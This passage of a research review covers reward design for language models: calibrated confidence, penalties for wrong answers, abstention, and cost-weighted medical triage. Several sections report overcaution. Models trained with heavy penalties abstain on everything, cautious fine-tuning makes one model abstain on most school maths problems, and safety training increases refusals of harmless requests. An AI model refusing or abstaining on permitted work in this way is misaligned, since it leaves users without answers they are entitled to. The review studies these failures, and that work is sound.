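where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.8, it earns 0.96 when it is right and −0.64 when it is wrong, an average of 0.32. If it reports 0.6, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36, so the honest figure pays better.

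The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average. The new reward reduced this gap to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% after ordinary training). On six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 in a patient's probability could still easily put it on the wrong side of a threshold of 0.17.

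This reward would not solve the triage problem even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. A model that reports its confidence honestly earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right, so it earns most by giving the most probable answer. For the first patient in the earlier example, that is C with a confidence of 0.40. This confidence is calibrated, but with error costs of 5 to 1, the right action is D, and the model's report leaves out D's probability of 0.25. The model would need to report a probability for every level, and a program or a second step would need to apply the error costs to those probabilities.

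### A fixed penalty for errors

Training that treats both errors equally can leave a model too passive. In *When2Speak* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning made models too reluctant to join a group conversation. The paper used a reward with unequal penalties to correct this. Most work that uses such rewards with language models tries instead to make them hold back when they are likely to be wrong.

Wei and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. Their training method reinforces sampled answers that score above their group's average. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. A right-or-wrong reward would give both −1, so the model would learn nothing from them. With 0 for abstaining, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. In a larger group where most of the other answers are correct, an abstention scores below the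 average and becomes less likely.

When Llama 3.1 8B could consult retrieved documents, this training cut its wrong answers on one question set from 43.5% to 19.4%. Its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so it did more than replace answers with abstentions. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
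| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. That step is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The researchers concluded that 0 gives the best balance, but their score weighs the two equally, so a hospital, where wrong answers can do more harm, might reasonably prefer 0.5.

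In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard maths problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The last two columns of the table, which we calculated from their results, show what three of the copies would score per problem if a wrong answer lost 1 point or 10.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
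|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems. Of the three copies, it scores best when a wrong answer loses 10 points and worst when a wrong answer loses 1. Whether a model abstains too often therefore depends on how much wrong answers harm its users, and a model with a fixed rule for abstaining can suit only some of them.

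### When caution goes too far

Some refusals are excessive at any cost ratio. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, and it learned to abstain on everything, which scores 0. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, because it had learned to answer the easy puzzles and skip the hard ones. Even that copy nearly collapsed early in training, when it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but the rate later fell to about 10%.

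*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses why a model can get stuck. In a simple version of this training, where s is the chance that the model answers, its log-odds of answering change at a speed proportional to

s × (1 − s)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, so the same reward moves the log-odds about 25 times more slowly in the second case. The factor also weakens the term that normally pulls a model back towards its behaviour before training. In practice, if every sampled response to a question abstains, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. One remedy, from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), is to give a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can usually answer, and to adjust that reward as training proceeds.

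Training can also make a model cautious in cases where the reward never favoured caution. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether computer programs were correct or buggy. Answering "correct" always received a fixed reward. Answering "buggy" received a different reward, but only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. When the average reward for reporting a real bug was twice the reward for answering "correct", the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times as large, one model recognised only 45% of the correct programs and the other 52%. A false bug report received no reward, so the models lost reward on each of these mistakes. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the mistakes to training on the buggy programs, which also shifted the models' answers about correct ones. A triage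 model trained with a very large penalty for missed emergencies might likewise over-triage more than the penalty justifies.

Fine-tuning on cautious labels can make a model abstain even on kinds of questions it was not trained on. Wei and colleagues tested a method that labels a training question "I don't know" if the model fails it in all 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems, which were not part of its training, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the reward of 1, 0 and −1 abstained on only 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right. Safety training can also make chatbots too cautious. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), one version of the reward increased refusals of harmless requests without clearly improving safety.

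In triage, the corresponding worry is excess referrals. Among the chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (correlation −0.73). Training can reduce this trade-off by improving a model's ability to tell cases apart. *MedGuardBench* (2026) describes training models to judge whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient, with the largest penalty for missing an unsafe case and a smaller one for a false alarm. In one model, MedGemma 4B, this training raised the share of unsafe cases caught from 97.9% to 98.2% and lowered the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 16.3%.

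Developers need to check high-risk cases separately, because a model's average score can rise while its score on those cases falls. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), training on final outcomes alone raised a diagnostic model's average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered its score on high-risk cases from 0.160 to 0.098. The test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the result is more useful as a warning about evaluation than as an estimate of the harm.

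### One model for different penalties

Users with different error costs could each have their own copy of a model, but it would be simpler for one model to follow a threshold in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. The prompt gives a target t, and the reward follows the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

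In an earlier attempt with the same reward, the model behaved almost identically at every target. He and colleagues traced this failure to a step that divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain. The wrong ones lose 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at a target of 0.9. After the method subtracts the average and divides by the spread, the wrong responses score −1 and the abstentions +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The researchers removed the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high targets, which keeps large penalties from dominating training without changing the threshold.

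As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. This clear response counts against Mohamadi and colleagues' argument that one model lacks the capacity to follow many penalties. Their own single model responded only weakly. But learning to follow a threshold does not help much if the model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The 81% accuracy was still short of the 90% target, and on a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

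The method is closely related to the reward for honest confidence. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence q is above the target, and scores "correct − t" each time. Adding up these scores over all targets from 0 to q gives

correct × q − q² / 2

and doubling this gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Rewarding honest confidence is therefore equivalent to training for every target at once, with equal weight on each. The two methods also performed similarly. Direct training scored slightly higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236), and reported confidence scored slightly higher with the smaller one (0.235 against 0.214). Reported confidence has the practical advantage that a hospital can compare it with real outcomes before choosing a threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a model's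 confidence scores at several error tolerances so that users with different costs can share them.

### Teaching the decision rule

Penalties for wrong answers cover only one kind of error. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, from October 2026, Yamin and colleagues tried to teach small models the full rule, with a cost for each kind of error. They turned 10 records from each of 20 public datasets into short written cases. The topics included loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and students dropping out.

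The models first estimated the probability of the event five times, without seeing any actions or costs. The average of the five served as the model's belief. In a new conversation, the model saw the same case with a decision to make, and gave its probability again along with its choice. The researchers used five pairs of costs:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
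| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 |

They presented each pair in eight ways: as an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a trading contract, a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one, a choice between selling now and holding out, a ratio of losses, and a ratio of rewards. This variety helps distinguish a model that follows the general rule from one that is merely cautious. At a threshold of 0.09, a model that puts the event at 0.30 should pay 100 to insure against a loss of 1,100. It should also choose a fee of 1,100 paid only if the event happens over a guaranteed fee of 100. A merely cautious model would buy the insurance but wrongly take the guaranteed fee.

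The researchers then fine-tuned six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each training target combined the model's own earlier belief with the action that minimises expected cost under that belief. For example, if a model's five estimates of the probability that a student will drop out average 0.60, the target belief is always 0.60. The target action is to offer support when a missed dropout is ten times as bad as unnecessary support, and to hold back when unnecessary support is five times as bad as a missed dropout. Some versions of the models learned to answer directly, and others learned to write out the calculation first.

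Before training, between a quarter and a half of the direct answers contradicted the probability the model gave in the same response, and larger models did little better. Training reduced this error for every model. The improvement carried over to five datasets the researchers had kept out of training. For five of the six models, the error rate on those datasets was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects, and for the sixth it was lower.

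The training carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When it left out a whole class of presentations, such as both insurance and intervention, the models' direct answers still contradicted the stated probability in 16% to 43% of cases. When it included one member of the class, the models did better on the other. The models seem to have learned partly the general rule and partly how to read particular kinds of payoff.

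Writing out the calculation gave the best results. After training, the three strongest models made errors in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar presentations, but the gain was small because they had made errors in only 5% to 8% of cases when asked to reason without training. With an entirely new class of presentations, three of the six models did worse than before training. For a capable model, asking for the calculation may be nearly as good as fine-tuning, and safer when the wording is unfamiliar.

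Including payoffs in the prompt also distorted the models' beliefs, shifting the probabilities in their direct answers by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond the variation that the researchers expected from random sampling. A shift of that size could lower a patient's estimated probability from 0.25 to 0.05, and so change the model's choice from the emergency department to waiting, although nothing about the patient had changed. Training reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shift hardly changed with new presentations, but it was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones.

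These results measure whether a model's actions match its beliefs, without testing whether the beliefs are accurate. If a model wrongly assigns an emergency a probability of 0.05, this training teaches it to keep that estimate and act on it. A model could also ignore its belief and always guard against whichever error has the higher cost in the prompt. For any belief between 0.17 and 0.83, this shortcut would give the right action for all four unequal cost pairs. Costs that put the threshold close to the model's belief would be a harder test.

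### Missing costs and who sets them

A general rule works only if someone supplies the costs. To test whether models detect a missing cost, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long an intervention takes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

Without training, the models' direct answers correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Half the cases were complete, so always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After training, the smallest Gemma model was right 85% of the time and the others at least 93%. But these models were worse at making the decision itself and got 12% to 27% of the complete cases wrong. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and passed the complete cases to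 another that had learned to write out the calculation. This combination got both steps right in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six model sizes.

Such a check is more useful to a clinic setting up a triage service than to a patient using it, because the clinic can supply a cost ratio and a worried parent cannot be expected to. A warning that the ratio is missing would keep the model from applying one that nobody chose. Yamin and colleagues attributed much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to that problem.

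When developers build error costs into training, they set those costs for everyone who uses the model. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 1.5 for underestimating how severe a case is, 2.0 for missing a warning sign of danger and 3.0 for advice that could harm the particular patient. None of its eight safety penalties is for over-triage. These penalties may be sensible, but a clinic that adopted the model could not see them in the model's answers or change them with a prompt.

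### Training on a four-level scale

Most of this research involves only two choices, such as acting or holding back, so it cannot show whether training removes a tendency to choose the middle action. The same methods extend to four triage levels, but researchers have tested only parts of this.

| Method | Tested on | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost matrix in the loss | five-level triage, with a specialised network | a chatbot's triage advice |
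| Quantile loss | price prediction, with language models | triage levels |
| Model's own beliefs and the cost-minimising action | two actions | four levels |

A cost matrix lists the cost of every possible error. At 5 to 1, with costs that grow by the same amount for each level, it would be:

| Patient belongs at | Model says A | Model says B | Model says C | Model says D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
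| B: weeks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| D: emergency department | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, trained a network with a matrix of this kind on a database of 418,100 emergency department visits, each with a five-level triage label. The network combines vital signs with the output of a small language model that reads the patient's main complaint, and it produces a probability for each level rather than written advice. The researchers varied only the ratio of the two penalties in training. The last column counts each under-triaged patient as five over-triaged ones, however many levels the error spans.

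| Ratio in training | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Weighted errors per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 77.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 68.1 |
| 3 to 1 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 63.1 |
| 5 to 1 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 58.5 |

The matrix worked as intended, but it increased over-triage. Raising the penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage from 3:1 to 5:1 led to about two more over-triaged patients for each case of under-triage it prevented. That is worthwhile if under-triage is five times as bad as over-triage. Qiang and colleagues preferred 3:1 as a practical compromise between the two errors and overall predictive performance. Their reason is technical, though the choice is partly medical and ethical. Their error rates combine all five triage levels, so they do not show whether the network stopped rating severe cases too close to the middle.

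This kind of training can also distort probabilities. The penalty in *CRS-Triage* is the average cost of an answer drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. For the first patient, accurate probabilities would give a penalty of 3.26, while putting all the probability on D would give 1.25. The penalty alone would teach the network to be certain of an emergency that has a one in four chance of being real. Qiang and colleagues combine it with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and at 3 to 1 the network's calibration error was 0.021, lower than that of any system they compared it with. The risk may be greater at higher ratios. If a hospital applied its own cautious threshold to probabilities already skewed toward caution, it would count the error costs twice.

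Building the costs into training may not be worth the effort. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several cost-aware training methods with ordinary cross-entropy on five datasets, and each method reduced the cost of errors on some datasets and increased it on others. On one set of wildlife images, weighting the examples by cost helped when the researchers trained the whole network but hurt when they trained only its last stage.

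The quantile loss described earlier keeps error costs separate from the model's beliefs. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaced the part of a language model that chooses the next word with one that predicts several quantiles of a price. A triage model could predict quantiles of urgency the same way. A clinic that weighs under-triage and over-triage equally would use the 0.50 quantile, and one that weighs under-triage five times as heavily would use the 0.83 quantile of the same forecast. This assumes that each additional level of error adds the same cost, whereas a cost matrix can assign an especially high cost to a missed emergency.

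The most direct way to teach a chatbot would be to extend the method of Yamin and colleagues to four levels. The model would give its probabilities for A to D in a separate conversation, and a program would use them to calculate the level with the lowest expected cost for each set of error costs. That level would be the training target. For the first patient, the target would be C at equal costs and D at 5 to 1. For the milder patient, it would be B at equal costs, C at 5 to 1 and D at 20 to 1. A model that always chose C would match only two of these five targets.
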